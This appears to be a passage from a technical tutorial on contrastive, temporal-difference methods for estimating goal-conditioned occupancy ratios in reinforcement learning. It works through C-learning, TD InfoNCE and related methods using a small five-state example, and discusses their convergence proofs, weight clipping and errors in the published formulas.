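As in Monte Carlo training, the random states can come from another fixed distribution, because the weights and the critic's odds then change by the same factor. More importantly, the data must include the actions the policy would take. The weight for a2 at h comes from runs that started at x2. If no run had taken a2, the critic would have had no transition to learn from, and that weight would have depended on how the network was initialized or how it generalized.

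### The Bellman equation for the ratio

Write R(s, a, g) for the classifier's odds. In the loss, the triple (s, a, g) has a positive weight of (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ p(g) E[w] and a negative weight of p(g). The best odds are the first divided by the second:

R(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[ R(s′, a′, g) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value at one step in terms of the value at the next. It is also the occupancy recursion divided by p(g). Its first term acts as a reward, but the agent never has to calculate it. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one could estimate this reward with a second classifier, trained to tell next states from random ones, and then apply ordinary Q-learning.

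To solve the equation for (x1, g2), start at the goal. An agent at g2 stays there, and the marginal of g2 is 5/12, so

R(g2, g2) = 0.5 × 12/5 + 0.5 × R(g2, g2) = 1.2 + 0.5 × R(g2, g2)

which gives 2.4. Action a2 at h leads straight to g2, so its ratio is 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.4 as well. From x1 the next state is h, not g2, so the first term is zero and the ratio is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. The Monte Carlo ratio for the same pair is 0.

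These values are unknown in advance, so the learner applies the equation repeatedly to its current estimates. If every score starts at 0, all the odds start at 1.

| Round | R(g2, g2) | R(h, a2, g2) | R(x1, g2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2.225 | 2.225 | 1.025 |
| Limit | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The estimate for x1 gets worse in the first round because it relies on a poor estimate for h. But the largest of the three errors halves each round, from 1.4 to 0.7, 0.35 and 0.175.

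### What the convergence proof covers

In the C-learning paper's proof, Lemma 1 states that the optimal classifier's odds satisfy the Bellman equation, and Lemma 2 states that applying the equation repeatedly to a table of odds converges to the correct odds. For Lemma 2, Eysenbach and colleagues treat the odds as a Q-function and cite a 1994 convergence theorem for Q-learning by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh. We can also see the convergence directly. If every entry is wrong by at most ε, one round leaves an error of at most γε, because the first term of the equation is exact and the second averages the old errors and multiplies them by γ.

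Lemma 3 connects the Bellman equation to the loss. C-learning assigns a label of 1 to next states and γw/(1 + γw) to random states. Averaging these labels for each triple and converting the average into odds gives the right side of the equation. Corollary 3.1 combines these steps to show that a tabular classifier trained by C-learning converges to the optimal one.

Lemma 3 depends on giving each random state a weight of 1 + γw. Let γ be 0.5, and suppose that the next step from some anchor leads equally often to odds of 0 and odds of 4 for a goal it can't reach immediately. The right answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two soft labels are 0 and 2/3, and their plain average, 1/3, corresponds to odds of only 0.5. With weights of 1 and 3, the average is 1/2 and the odds are 1. Code that uses the soft labels but leaves out the weights will therefore underestimate the ratio whenever the next step is uncertain.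 (An appendix to the paper derives the same labels from a squared-error loss on the classifier's output, but prints the weight as γw, which would give odds of 2 here.)

The result holds for a fixed policy and marginal, with a separate table entry for every triple and updates that move each entry to its expected label. Real training takes small steps based on a few sampled transitions. Lemma 3 shows that the targets agree, but it doesn't analyse those noisy steps. With a neural network, changing one score also changes other scores, and with them the weights that set the next targets, so the argument that errors shrink by a factor of γ no longer applies.

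New data changes the marginal too. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the best action for a goal doesn't depend on p(g), so this changes the classifier's task but not the policy's. That holds once the critic has adjusted to the new marginal. Until then, the next-state term reflects the new marginal while w still reflects the old one. If a goal has just become twice as common, its correct ratios have halved, but the weights are still twice as large as they should be. The critic then overestimates actions that reach the goal later relative to actions that reach it immediately.

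### Choosing the next action

Choosing actions only requires scoring each future state under the command to reach it. C-learning's critic therefore doesn't take the commanded goal as a separate input, which it would need to score every future state under every command. C-learning draws the next action from π(a′ | s′, g), using the random state g as the command. The first term of the loss doesn't depend on the command, because the next state depends only on s and a. The critic learns how likely g is as a future state under the policy commanded to reach g, divided by p(g).

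This removes the average over commands that affects Monte Carlo training. In the earlier example with a shortcut and a detour, C-learning would correctly rank the shortcut above the detour for g1, giving it twice the ratio.

Matching the command to the future state also means that the critic no longer describes a single probability distribution for a given anchor. From x1, h, g1 and g2 each have an occupancy of 0.5 when the agent pursues them, so the occupancies add up to 1.5. An agent can be good at reaching many goals, even though it can pursue only one at a time. It would therefore be a mistake here to correct the scores so that the ratio averages 1 over the marginal.

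Blier and colleagues show that in continuous spaces the total can be infinite for optimal goal-reaching policies. Their example is an environment where the agent can reach any state with a single action. They also show that the corresponding Bellman equation can have more than one solution, although one is smaller than all the others. The tabular proof therefore doesn't carry over to continuous spaces as it stands.

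Eysenbach and colleagues prove in Lemma 5 that, in the tabular case, choosing the highest-scoring action improves the policy. If the agent takes the highest-scoring action for g once and then follows its old policy, the occupancy of g can't fall, because that action is at least as good as the old policy's average action. Repeating the argument at each later step shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state.

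The lemma assumes accurate occupancies. Together with Corollary 3.1, it implies that alternating full evaluation with improvement leads to the optimal policy. This policy satisfies the equation in Lemma 4, which replaces the average over a′ with a maximum. As printed, Lemma 4 applies to any policy's optimal classifier, but the equation holds only if the policy is optimal. In practice, training alternates small updates to the critic and the policy without waiting for either to converge.

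### Clipped weights

Because the weights are odds, a small error in a probability near 1 becomes a large error in the weight. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.995 gives 199. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the weights grew very large in their control experiments, probably because the classifier was overconfident, so they capped them. The cap was 50 on a finger-spinning task and the Sawyer robot arm tasks, and 2 on the others. They used a cap of 20 when predicting the future states of simulated walking robots from recorded data.

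A cap biases the estimate downwards. With a cap of 2 in the five-state example, the ratio for g2 at h falls from 2.4 to 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2. At x1 it falls from 1.2 to 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The cap's effect on the choice of action depends on the environment. Along a fixed path to a goal where the agent stays, an active cap multiplies the ratio of every anchor more than one step from the goal by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. This may help explain why the exact cap made little difference in ablations.

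When outcomes are random, capping the odds can change which action ranks higher. Suppose a risky action leads to odds of 30 a fifth of the time and odds of 0 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to odds of 3. The averages are 6 and 3, so the risky action is better. With a cap of 2, the averages become 0.4 and 2, and the agent chooses the safe action.

Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the cap as a limit on the planning horizon and suggest 1/(1 − γ) as a reasonable value. That is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 2 in the five-state example, where the cap has already lowered the ratio at x1. In a discrete environment the occupancy can't exceed 1, so the true ratio can be as high as 1/p(g), which depends on how rare the goal is. With 1,000 equally common states, a correct weight can reach 1,000 whatever the discount factor. The heuristic may help prevent overconfidence, but it can also lower correct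 weights.

Their own settings didn't follow the heuristic closely. They tuned γ for each task, because it was the most sensitive setting, and chose 0.3 for a robotic hand, 0.7 for handling a pen and 0.9 for reaching with a Jaco arm. The heuristic would give caps of about 1.4, 3.3 and 10, but they used 2 for all three.

### Mixing in recorded futures

Importance weighting is noisy when the policy's futures are rare among the random states, since a few samples then carry most of the weight. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this noise by adding the Monte Carlo loss. If β is the weight on the C-learning loss and 1 − β the weight on the Monte Carlo loss, the best ratio satisfies

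R = β [ (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[R′] ] + (1 − β) R_MC

where R′ is the ratio at the next step and R_MC is the ratio in the recorded runs. They used β = 0.6 for pushing an object and opening a drawer with the Sawyer arm, and 1 (pure C-learning) for every other control task. On many tasks the mixture made no difference, but they describe it as crucial for some of the Sawyer tasks.

In the implementation, half of each batch uses random states as candidate futures, and the other half is divided between next states and recorded future states in the proportions β and 1 − β. With β = 0.6, the batch has 50 per cent random states, 30 per cent next states and 20 per cent recorded future states.

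The mixture restores part of the Monte Carlo bias. The recorded ratio for (x1, g2) is 0, so with β = 0.6 the estimate is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The loss grows with the number of steps before two runs join. If every recorded run from an anchor takes k steps to reach the first state it shares with runs to the goal, the estimate keeps only β^k of its correct value, which is 8 per cent for β = 0.6 and k = 5.

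Errors in the weights also fade faster, because an error at the next step now affects the current estimate by a factor of βγ instead of γ. With β = 0.6 and the usual γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.594 instead of 0.99. A smaller β therefore makes training more stable but weakens long-range stitching. The contrastive RL paper includes a similar combination under the name "NCE + C-learning".

### Q-learning with hindsight relabelling

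C-learning closely resembles Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, an older way of training goal-reaching agents. In some of the older method's training examples, the next state replaces the commanded goal and the target is 1. In the others, the goal is a random state g and the target is γQ(s′, a′, g). The share of random goals, λ, is a hyperparameter, and Eysenbach and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which performance depended heavily on it.

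In the C-learning loss, next states have weight 1 − γ and random states have weight 1 + γw. For a fixed policy, the correct w averages 1 over the marginal, so the two weights are on average 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Making Q-learning use the same proportions gives

λ = (1 + γ) / 2

At γ = 0.99, this means 99.5 per cent random goals, or 199 for every next-state goal. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the prediction in a five-by-five grid with noisy position readings, where they could calculate the true occupancy exactly. Across a range of discount factors, Q-learning was most accurate when the share of random goals was close to the predicted share, and a badly chosen share made it less accurate than a uniform guess. In a separate maze task, a well-chosen share could halve the agent's final distance from the goal.

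The targets for random goals still differ. C-learning multiplies the odds by γ, whereas Q-learning multiplies the probability. If the prediction at the next step is 1/2 and γ is 0.5, C-learning's target is 1/3 and Q-learning's is 1/4. Q-learning's target is always lower, so Eysenbach and colleagues predicted that it would underestimate occupancy. In their grid experiment, its predicted occupancies did add up to less than 1.

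A small example shows that the right share does not make Q-learning exact. Take ten states, each of which always leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9 and a uniform marginal. The occupancy of an agent's own state is 1, so the correct ratio is 10. The average label for that state gives

Q = (1 − λ) / [ (1 − λ) + (λ/10)(1 − γ) ]

and the odds are 100(1 − λ)/λ. These are 100 with equal shares of next-state and random goals and about 5.3 at the predicted share of 0.95. The prediction relies on w being close to its average of 1, but here w is 10 for the agent's own state and 0 for all the others. (Eysenbach and colleagues use the same kind of environment to show that Q-learning fails to recover occupancy. Their printed algebra contains errors, but the conclusion holds.)

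Blier and colleagues also doubt that relabelling fully solves the problem of sparse rewards in continuous spaces with noisy dynamics. They add that relabelling would work unchanged in some noise-free environments, where an agent can reach a goal exactly.

### Fitting the ratio by squared error

The Bellman equation for the ratio doesn't require a classifier. A function u(s, a, g) can fit the ratio directly by minimizing

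L(u) = ½ E[ ( u(s, a, g) − γ ū(s′, a′, g) )² ] − (1 − γ) E[ u(s, a, s′) ]

where g is a random state and ū is a frozen copy of u. Setting the derivative for one triple to zero gives p(g)(u − γE[ū]) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a), and dividing by p(g) recovers the Bellman equation. A tabular learner would therefore also arrive at 1.2 for (x1, g2).

Blier and colleagues derived this kind of update for successor states, which differ from occupancy by the scaling and the treatment of time 0 described earlier. The second term of the loss keeps the variance finite. A naive method would sample a random goal and give a reward of 1/p(g) if it matched the next state. With N equally common states, the reward would be N in one of every N samples on average and zero otherwise, so its mean would be 1 and its variance N − 1. In a continuous space, a match would never occur. Since we know the matching goal is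 s′, we can evaluate u there and get the same average contribution from every transition without waiting for a match.

Squared error and the binary loss weight the same relative error differently. Suppose an estimate is 10 per cent too high for one state with a ratio of 1 and another with a ratio of 100, and both states are equally common in the marginal. The second error adds 10,000 times as much as the first to the squared-error loss, but only about twice as much to the binary loss. Training with squared error therefore favours accuracy on an anchor's most characteristic futures and allows large relative errors elsewhere. Its estimates can represent a ratio of zero, for which the log ratio is minus infinity, but they can also be negative.

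More is known about its convergence too, because Blier and colleagues transfer three results from ordinary temporal-difference learning. The tabular method converges if training visits every pair of state and goal infinitely often. A model that is linear in its parameters converges if the states come from the long-run distribution of the policy under evaluation. Any smooth model converges, at least to a local optimum, if the process is also reversible, meaning that it moves from one state to another as often as it moves back. Few robot tasks are reversible, since a dropped object doesn't return to the gripper by itself.

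### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* uses the squared-error approach to prepare for any reward, not only goals. It writes the ratio as an inner product F(s, a, z)·B(g), where the vector z replaces the command and g can include an action. The policy for z chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. Once someone specifies a reward, z is the reward-weighted average of B over the data, which for a single goal is B(g). If F and B fit the ratio exactly for every z, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward. The paper suggests C-learning as another way to learn the underlying predictions. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) uses the same loss with a different model, in which all policies share one set of basis functions and each policy has its own weights for combining them.

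Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) examine whether this works in practice in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* They show that an exact fit needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which means six in the five-state example and infinitely many in a continuous space. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal Q-function can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. One reason is that a reward uncorrelated with B produces z = 0, so the reward has no effect on the prediction, however large it is. They also identify the loss as a temporal-difference form of least-squares importance fitting, an existing method for estimating probability ratios.

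Zheng and colleagues' other concern is that F determines the policy, which in turn determines what F should predict. They prove that the resulting update does not always shrink errors by a factor of γ, so the usual convergence argument fails. C-learning also changes its policy during training, but its optimality equation still shrinks errors, because the action that maximizes the ratio for g also maximizes the quantity the equation passes back. In the forward-backward method, the policy chooses the action that maximizes F·z, but the update passes back F·B(g) for some other g. A tiny change in F can therefore switch the action and cause a large change in F·B(g). They stress that this leaves convergence an open question and does not prove that the method diverges.

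One test of C-learning used an environment with three states, where one action keeps the agent at the start and the other two lead to absorbing states. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the ratio was still about 0.04. The loss used exact successor measures, so errors in bootstrapped predictions can't have caused this. A simplified version that predicts the future of one fixed policy reduced all its errors to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, though it had an easier target.

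This one-step version learns the ratio for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It scored higher than the original method in eight of ten benchmark domains and lower in two. The largest gain was from 246 to 645, on a four-legged robot. Keeping the policy fixed also loses some stitching, because the method takes the next action from the data. In the five-state example, every recorded transition from x1 to h continues with a1, so the ratio for (x1, g2) would be 0, as in Monte Carlo training.

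## How does temporal-difference InfoNCE change the derivation?

C-learning bootstraps the binary loss. In *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, Zheng and colleagues bootstrap the softmax loss and call the result temporal-difference InfoNCE (TD InfoNCE). The recursion and the importance weights carry over with two changes. An InfoNCE critic has a free constant, so the weights need normalizing. A softmax also compares all its candidates with each other, so the critic needs the commanded goal as an extra input.

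### The loss

Take a fixed policy π and an anchor (s, a). Of the B candidates, g₁ is the positive and the others come from the marginal. Write

q₁(s, a) = exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j)

for the probability that the softmax gives to g₁. The Monte Carlo loss is the average of −log q₁ with g₁ drawn from the anchor's occupancy. By the recursion for occupancy, g₁ is the next state s′ with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise comes from the future of (s′, a′), where the policy chooses a′. The loss therefore splits into two terms:

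L(f) = −(1 − γ) E[ log q₁(s, a) ], with g₁ = s′
  − γ E[ log q₁(s, a) ], with g₁ from the occupancy of (s′, a′)

Transitions alone can't provide samples for the second term, so, as in C-learning, we draw g₁ from the marginal and weight it by the occupancy ratio at the next step. The TD InfoNCE loss is

L(f) = −(1 − γ) E[ log q₁(s, a) ], with g₁ = s′
  − γ E[ w log q₁(s, a) ], with g₁ from the marginal

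where the weight is

w = exp f(s′, a′, g₁) / [ (1/B) Σ_j exp f(s′, a′, g_j) ]

Training passes no gradient through w. (Zheng and colleagues print the loss without its minus signs, but their algorithm minimizes a cross-entropy, which includes them.)

### Why the weights need normalizing

C-learning uses exp f(s′, a′, g) as the weight, with no denominator. With an InfoNCE critic, that weight would be wrong by a factor of e^{c(s′, a′)}, where c is the free constant.

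Suppose an agent at x1 in the five-state example is heading for g2. Its occupancy is 0.5 on h, from the next-state term, and 0.5 on g2, from the bootstrapped term. If the constant at (h, a2) were 1, the bootstrapped term would have 2.7 times its correct weight, and the critic would learn an occupancy of 0.27 on h and 0.73 on g2. If the constant were −5.55, the value the log-sum-exp penalty tends to produce with a batch of 256, the critic would learn an occupancy of 0.996 on h and only 0.004 on g2.

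Dividing by the average over the marginal removes the constant. Since the ratio is p^π(g | s′, a′)/p(g), that average is

Σ_g p(g) · e^c · p^π(g | s′, a′) / p(g) = e^c Σ_g p^π(g | s′, a′) = e^c

and e^c times the ratio, divided by e^c, is the ratio itself. This only works because the occupancies from a single anchor add up to 1.

In practice, B sampled states replace the whole marginal. The constant still cancels exactly, because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator. The remaining error comes from the ratios themselves:

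w = r₁ / r̄

where r₁ is the correct weight for g₁ and r̄ is the average ratio in the batch. This average is 1 in expectation but varies from batch to batch, and it includes r₁, so a candidate with a high ratio raises its own denominator.

The anchor (h, a2) has a ratio of 2.4 for g2, which makes up 5/12 of the marginal, and 0 for everything else. If g₁ is g2, its weight is B divided by the number of copies of g2 in the batch, which averages

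2.4 × [ 1 − (7/12)^B ]

This is 1.58 for batches of two, 2.12 for four and 2.37 for eight. At B = 256 the error is negligible, but only because g2 is common. In the earlier example of futures that make up one part in 100,000 of the marginal, the correct weight is 100,000, but w cannot exceed B. Most batches contain none of those futures, and because the weights still average 1, all the weight in those batches goes to states whose correct weight is zero.

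These errors do little harm if (s′, a′) is the only source of labels. The softmax for (s, a) then only has to match the softmax for (s′, a′) in every batch, which copies the differences between scores correctly. The errors matter when the loss combines labels from different sources, such as the next state and the states after it. From x1, the correct odds between h and g2 are 2.5 to 1. With batches of two, comparisons between h and g2 would give odds of 3 to 1, because the bootstrapped term has too little weight.

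### Separate inputs for the command and the future state

For a goal-conditioned policy, Zheng and colleagues extend the critic from f(s, a, g) to f(s, a, g′, g), where g′ is the commanded goal and g is the candidate future state. The critic is still an inner product of two networks' outputs, φ(s, a, g′)·ψ(g).

C-learning doesn't need the extra input because it always uses the future state as the command. A softmax can't do that, as we can see from the occupancies from x1. The agent can't stay at h, so suppose that when it is commanded to reach h, it takes either action with equal probability after getting there.

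| Commanded goal | Occupancy of h | Occupancy of g1 | Occupancy of g2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| g1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| g2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each row describes one policy and sums to 1. C-learning estimates only the diagonal, where the command matches the future state, and those entries sum to 1.5. Normalizing C-learning's weights as TD InfoNCE does would make every weight from x1 a third too small.

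The error would vary in size between anchors and penalize the most useful ones. Suppose an agent can go to a junction or into a corridor. From the junction it can reach any of ten rooms, with an occupancy of 0.5 on whichever room it is sent to. The corridor offers no choices and leads to just one of those rooms, with an occupancy of 0.4. For that room, the junction is the better option. But the junction's occupancies on the diagonal add up to at least 5, while the corridor's add up to 1, so after normalization the junction would score at most 0.1 and the corridor 0.4.

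With separate inputs, every candidate in a softmax belongs to the same row. The command can differ from the one used when the transition was recorded, because the next state depends only on s and a. The critic can therefore learn about x1 under command g2 even though every recorded run from x1 was heading for g1. A Monte Carlo critic with the same extra input would have no positive examples for that combination.

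The disadvantage is that the critic has to learn the whole table, although the policy uses only the diagonal. The softmax also trains the critic to predict where else the agent goes on its way to each goal.

### One update

The algorithm performs these steps for each batch:

1. Draw B transitions (s, a, s′), a commanded goal for each, and B random future states.
2. For each transition, sample the next action a′ from the policy at s′ under that transition's command.
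3. Score every anchor, together with its command, against all B next states and against all B random states. This gives two B by B matrices.
4. Use a slowly updated copy of the networks to score each (s′, a′), with the same command, against the same random states. Apply the softmax to each row to get the weights.
5. Compute the critic's loss. In the first matrix, the correct answer for each anchor is its own next state, and this part has weight 1 − γ. In the second, the weights from step 4 serve as soft labels, and this part has weight γ.
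6. Sample a new action at each s from the policy, score it against all B commanded goals, and compute the policy's loss, for which the correct answer is the anchor's own goal.
7. Update the critic and the policy by one gradient step each, then move the copied networks slightly towards the current ones.

Two details of the printed algorithm differ from the derivation. The first is a factor of B in step 4. The weights w average 1 over the batch, so each row of the weight matrix sums to B, while each row of labels for the next states sums to 1. Zheng and colleagues define the cross-entropy as a sum over the whole matrix, so the bootstrapped part gets B times too much weight. At γ = 0.99 and B = 256, the critic would converge to the occupancy for a discount factor of about 0.99996, with an average delay of about 25,000 steps instead of 100. An implementation should use the plain softmax as the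 labels, or average over the columns.

The second difference is that the derivation draws negatives for the next-state term from the marginal, while step 3 uses the next states of other transitions. In the five-state example, h makes up a third of the next states but a sixth of the marginal. The effect should usually be small, since this term has a weight of only 1 − γ.

The hyperparameters specify 16-dimensional vectors normalized to length 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1. Unless the code also multiplies the scores by a scaling factor, one candidate's likelihood relative to the marginal could be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. No weight could then exceed about 7.2 at B = 256.

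Step 3 compares every anchor with every random state, so one batch provides B² comparisons. C-learning gets only B from the same batch, because each random state needs a next action chosen under its own command. Zheng and colleagues tested each difference between the methods separately, and attribute TD InfoNCE's better performance to the softmax loss rather than to the normalized weights or the extra comparisons.

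### What the convergence proof covers

The proof in the appendix to *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* works with the distribution that the critic implies:

C(s, a, g) = p(g) exp f(s, a, g) / Σ_x p(x) exp f(s, a, x)

This sums to 1 over g whatever the scores are, and the free constant cancels in it. Zheng and colleagues replace the batch averages in the softmax and in the weights with exact averages over the marginal. Up to terms that don't depend on the critic, the loss then becomes the cross-entropy between C and the target

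(1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ C(s′, a′, g) ]

The target is a probability distribution because it is a weighted average of distributions. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so minimizing the loss sets C equal to the target. Each minimization applies the occupancy recursion once, so repeating it converges to the true occupancy from any starting point, for the same reason as in C-learning.

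If we start with equal scores in the five-state example, the ratios for g2 under the command g2 go through the same values as in C-learning.

The proof assumes a tabular critic, a fixed policy, known transition probabilities, a known marginal and exact minimization in every round. It doesn't cover the loss the algorithm uses, because a finite batch puts one random average inside another. Zheng and colleagues list this gap as a limitation and leave its analysis to future work. Their statement that the temporal-difference and Monte Carlo losses are equal for the optimal critic also holds only with exact weights.

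For a policy that improves during training, the temporal-difference InfoNCE derivation relies on the policy improvement result that Eysenbach and colleagues proved for C-learning (Lemma 5). The same argument applies because policy improvement uses only the diagonal entries of the table, and the target for a diagonal entry depends only on the diagonal entry at the next step.

The other entries are less stable. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally good but pass through different rooms. A tiny change in the critic can switch the policy from one route to the other, which abruptly changes the targets for those rooms. In a table, this doesn't affect the choice of action. But a neural network shares parameters between all the entries, so the disturbance can spread to the diagonal. Zheng and colleagues later examined a similar circular dependence between policy and predictions in forward-backward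 representations.

### The link to the successor representation

With a finite number of states, we can store the occupancy from each anchor as a list M(s, a) with one entry per state. Temporal-difference learning of the successor representation then uses the update

M(s, a) ← (1 − γ) e(s′) + γ M(s′, a′)

where e(s′) is a list with 1 at the next state and 0 everywhere else. This has the same form as the target in the convergence proof. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a special case of TD InfoNCE that uses every state instead of a random sample, and stores the probabilities directly instead of encoding them in inner products.

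The critic can therefore also evaluate a policy on an ordinary reward. If the reward r depends only on the state, then

Q^π(s, a) = r(s) + [γ / (1 − γ)] E[ w(s, a, g) r(g) ]

where g comes from the marginal and w(s, a, g) is the normalized weight for the anchor itself. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at g2. From x1, under the command g2, the expectation is 5/12 × 1.2 = 0.5 and the value is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is the value of the policy commanded to reach g2, which need not be the best policy for that reward.

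### The constant that remains

Normalizing the weights keeps the free constant out of the bootstrapped labels, but nothing removes it from the critic. The best critic is

f*(s, a, g′, g) = log[ p^π(g | s, a, g′) / p(g) ] + c(s, a, g′)

for any function c, where p^π(g | s, a, g′) is the occupancy under the command g′. The constant can differ between actions, so a policy that simply maximized the score could choose the wrong one. TD InfoNCE avoids this by using a softmax in the policy's loss too:

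−log[ exp f(s, a, g, g) / Σ_j exp f(s, a, g, g_j) ]

All the terms in this fraction have the same anchor and command, so the constant cancels. In the earlier example, a constant of 1 raised the score for going left above the score for going right. Dividing by the sum over random states removes that constant, so with a large batch the policy correctly goes right.

The cancellation is again exact for any batch size, but small batches can distort the comparison between actions. The sum includes the goal, so if the goal's ratio is far higher than the others, its probability is close to 1 whichever action the policy takes. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common states and the batch size is 256. The action left has an occupancy of 0.5 on the goal, with the remaining 0.5 spread evenly over all states. The action right has 0.4 on the goal and 0.6 on a single other state. Left is better, but right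 has a slightly lower expected loss, about 0.0041 against 0.0043, because the batch rarely contains that other state.

For learning from a fixed dataset, Zheng and colleagues penalize choosing actions far from the recorded ones. Their printed formula adds the squared distance to an objective that training should maximize, which would reward distance from the data, so the term should be subtracted instead.

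### Replacing the ratio

More recently, in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) kept the split into 1 − γ and γ but replaced the ratio with a generative model that turns random noise into samples from the occupancy. This model needs no negatives and has no free constant. To estimate a Q-function, they average the reward over states that the model generates.

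The data come from many people doing different tasks, with no record of what each person intended. The model receives an intention instead of a commanded goal. This intention is a vector that another network infers from the next state and action. Consecutive transitions are assumed to share an intention, so the model can bootstrap with the recorded next action. In the five-state example, the model would have no examples of an agent at x1 that intends to reach g2, so it would have to generalize from other states.

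A generative model can easily sample future states, but it is hard to compute how likely a particular state is, which we need to know to choose an action. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (Venugopal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns the density through a series of intermediate distributions, from Gaussian noise at k = 0 to the occupancy at k = 1. A network predicts the rate at which a state's log density changes with k. Integrating this rate from k = 0 to k = 1 and adding the known log density of the noise gives the log occupancy itself. The reference distribution is the noise, whose density we can evaluate, unlike that of the marginal in contrastive RL.

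The training loss has two terms. The next-state term has weight 1 − γ, and its target has an exact formula. The bootstrapped term has weight γ, and its target is the network's own prediction at (s′, a′). The method also loosens the rank limit on inner-product critics, because it sums many inner products, one at each point on the path, instead of using just one.

The loss as written needs samples of the states that follow (s′, a′), which TD InfoNCE obtains by reweighting random states. The loss as written also describes the policy that collected the data, whereas TD InfoNCE can evaluate a policy that has never been run. Venugopal and colleagues compare their method with Monte Carlo contrastive RL and several temporal-difference methods, but not with TD InfoNCE.

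### Stitching without a bootstrapped ratio

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* presents bootstrapping as the way to join pieces of different runs. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) builds part of this ability into the critic. Its method, Temporal Metric Distillation, learns a quasimetric, which is a distance that can depend on direction but obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from x1 to g2 therefore can't exceed the sum of the distances from x1 to h and from h to g2, even if no run covers the whole route. The method combines this constraint with a contrastive loss and a form of temporal-difference learning.

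*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues) argues that Monte Carlo methods with neural networks can also achieve some stitching, and that larger models may make bootstrapping less necessary. In the five-state example, though, a Monte Carlo critic could get the route from x1 to g2 right only by departing from the optimum of its loss.

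### When recorded transitions mislead

TD InfoNCE corrects for the policy's choice of later actions but assumes that the recorded transitions show what would happen if the learner took the same actions. This assumption is wrong if whoever collected the data could observe something that the learner can't. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. An expert who can feel the wind moves forward only when it is safe. In the data, moving forward never leads into the lava, so a learner that can't feel the wind overestimates how safe moving forward is.

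Huang and colleagues analyse Monte Carlo contrastive RL, but bootstrapping wouldn't help because the error is already present in a single transition. Instead, they train a pessimistic model of the environment and use the futures it generates under the learner's own actions as positives. When the expert chose a different action, the data don't include the result of moving forward, so the model predicts a bad outcome, within limits set by how smoothly outcomes vary between similar situations.

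Suppose the wind is safe 70 per cent of the time, and the expert moves forward only when it is safe and always does so then. The recorded success rate of moving forward is 100 per cent. If we assume that moving forward would have failed the other 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 70 per cent, which in this case is the true rate for an agent that can't feel the wind. TD InfoNCE would learn that moving forward always succeeds if it were trained on the same transitions.

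## How close do trained critics come, and how do the methods compare on the same tasks?

The derivations describe a critic at the minimum of its loss. A trained network only approaches that minimum, and in most environments we can't tell how close it gets, because we don't know the true occupancy. We can calculate the occupancy exactly in a small grid, and researchers have used such grids to test all three methods. Most other experiments measure how often the trained agent reaches its goal, which depends on much more than the critic.

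### C-learning on a noisy grid

Eysenbach and colleagues tested C-learning on the same noisy five-by-five grid they used to study Q-learning. The agent observes a random point inside its cell, so the critic's inputs are continuous and almost never repeat. The underlying problem still has only 25 states and four actions, which makes the true occupancy easy to compute.

Let T₀ hold the probability of each next cell for every cell and action, and let T hold the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell when the policy chooses the action. The probabilities k steps after a given action are then T₀T^(k−1), and the occupancy is

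P = (1 − γ) T₀ (I + γT + γ²T² + …) = (1 − γ) T₀ (I − γT)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. The sum starts with the next state and its weights add up to 1, so the misprint in the paper's Definition 1 does not affect the test. Each cell has an area of 1, and the observed point is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so the density at a point equals the occupancy of its cell.

Eysenbach and colleagues collected data by running a randomly generated policy 100 times for 100 steps each, which gives about 100 steps for each combination of cell and action. With each method, they trained a small network with 32 hidden units for 1,000 updates. They scored the predictions by KL divergence, the average of log(true/predicted) over states drawn from the true occupancy. A perfect prediction scores zero. If the truth is 50/50 between two states and the prediction is 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02.

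In the first test, the methods predicted the future of the policy that had collected the data. Monte Carlo and temporal-difference C-learning had similar errors, while Q-learning with hindsight relabelling had an error more than three times as large. The theory predicts the similarity, because the two versions of C-learning have the same optimum when a single policy, with no changing commands, is evaluated on data it collected.

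The second test used one random policy to collect the data and another as the target. Temporal-difference C-learning had a 14 per cent lower divergence than Q-learning, and Monte Carlo C-learning did poorly. The Monte Carlo critic was estimating future states under the policy that collected the data instead of the target policy, so more data would not have helped.

A 14 per cent lead is modest because the divergence grows with the square of the error when errors are small, so the typical error is about 7 per cent smaller. Eysenbach and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used for either test, and a different pair of policies might have produced a different gap.

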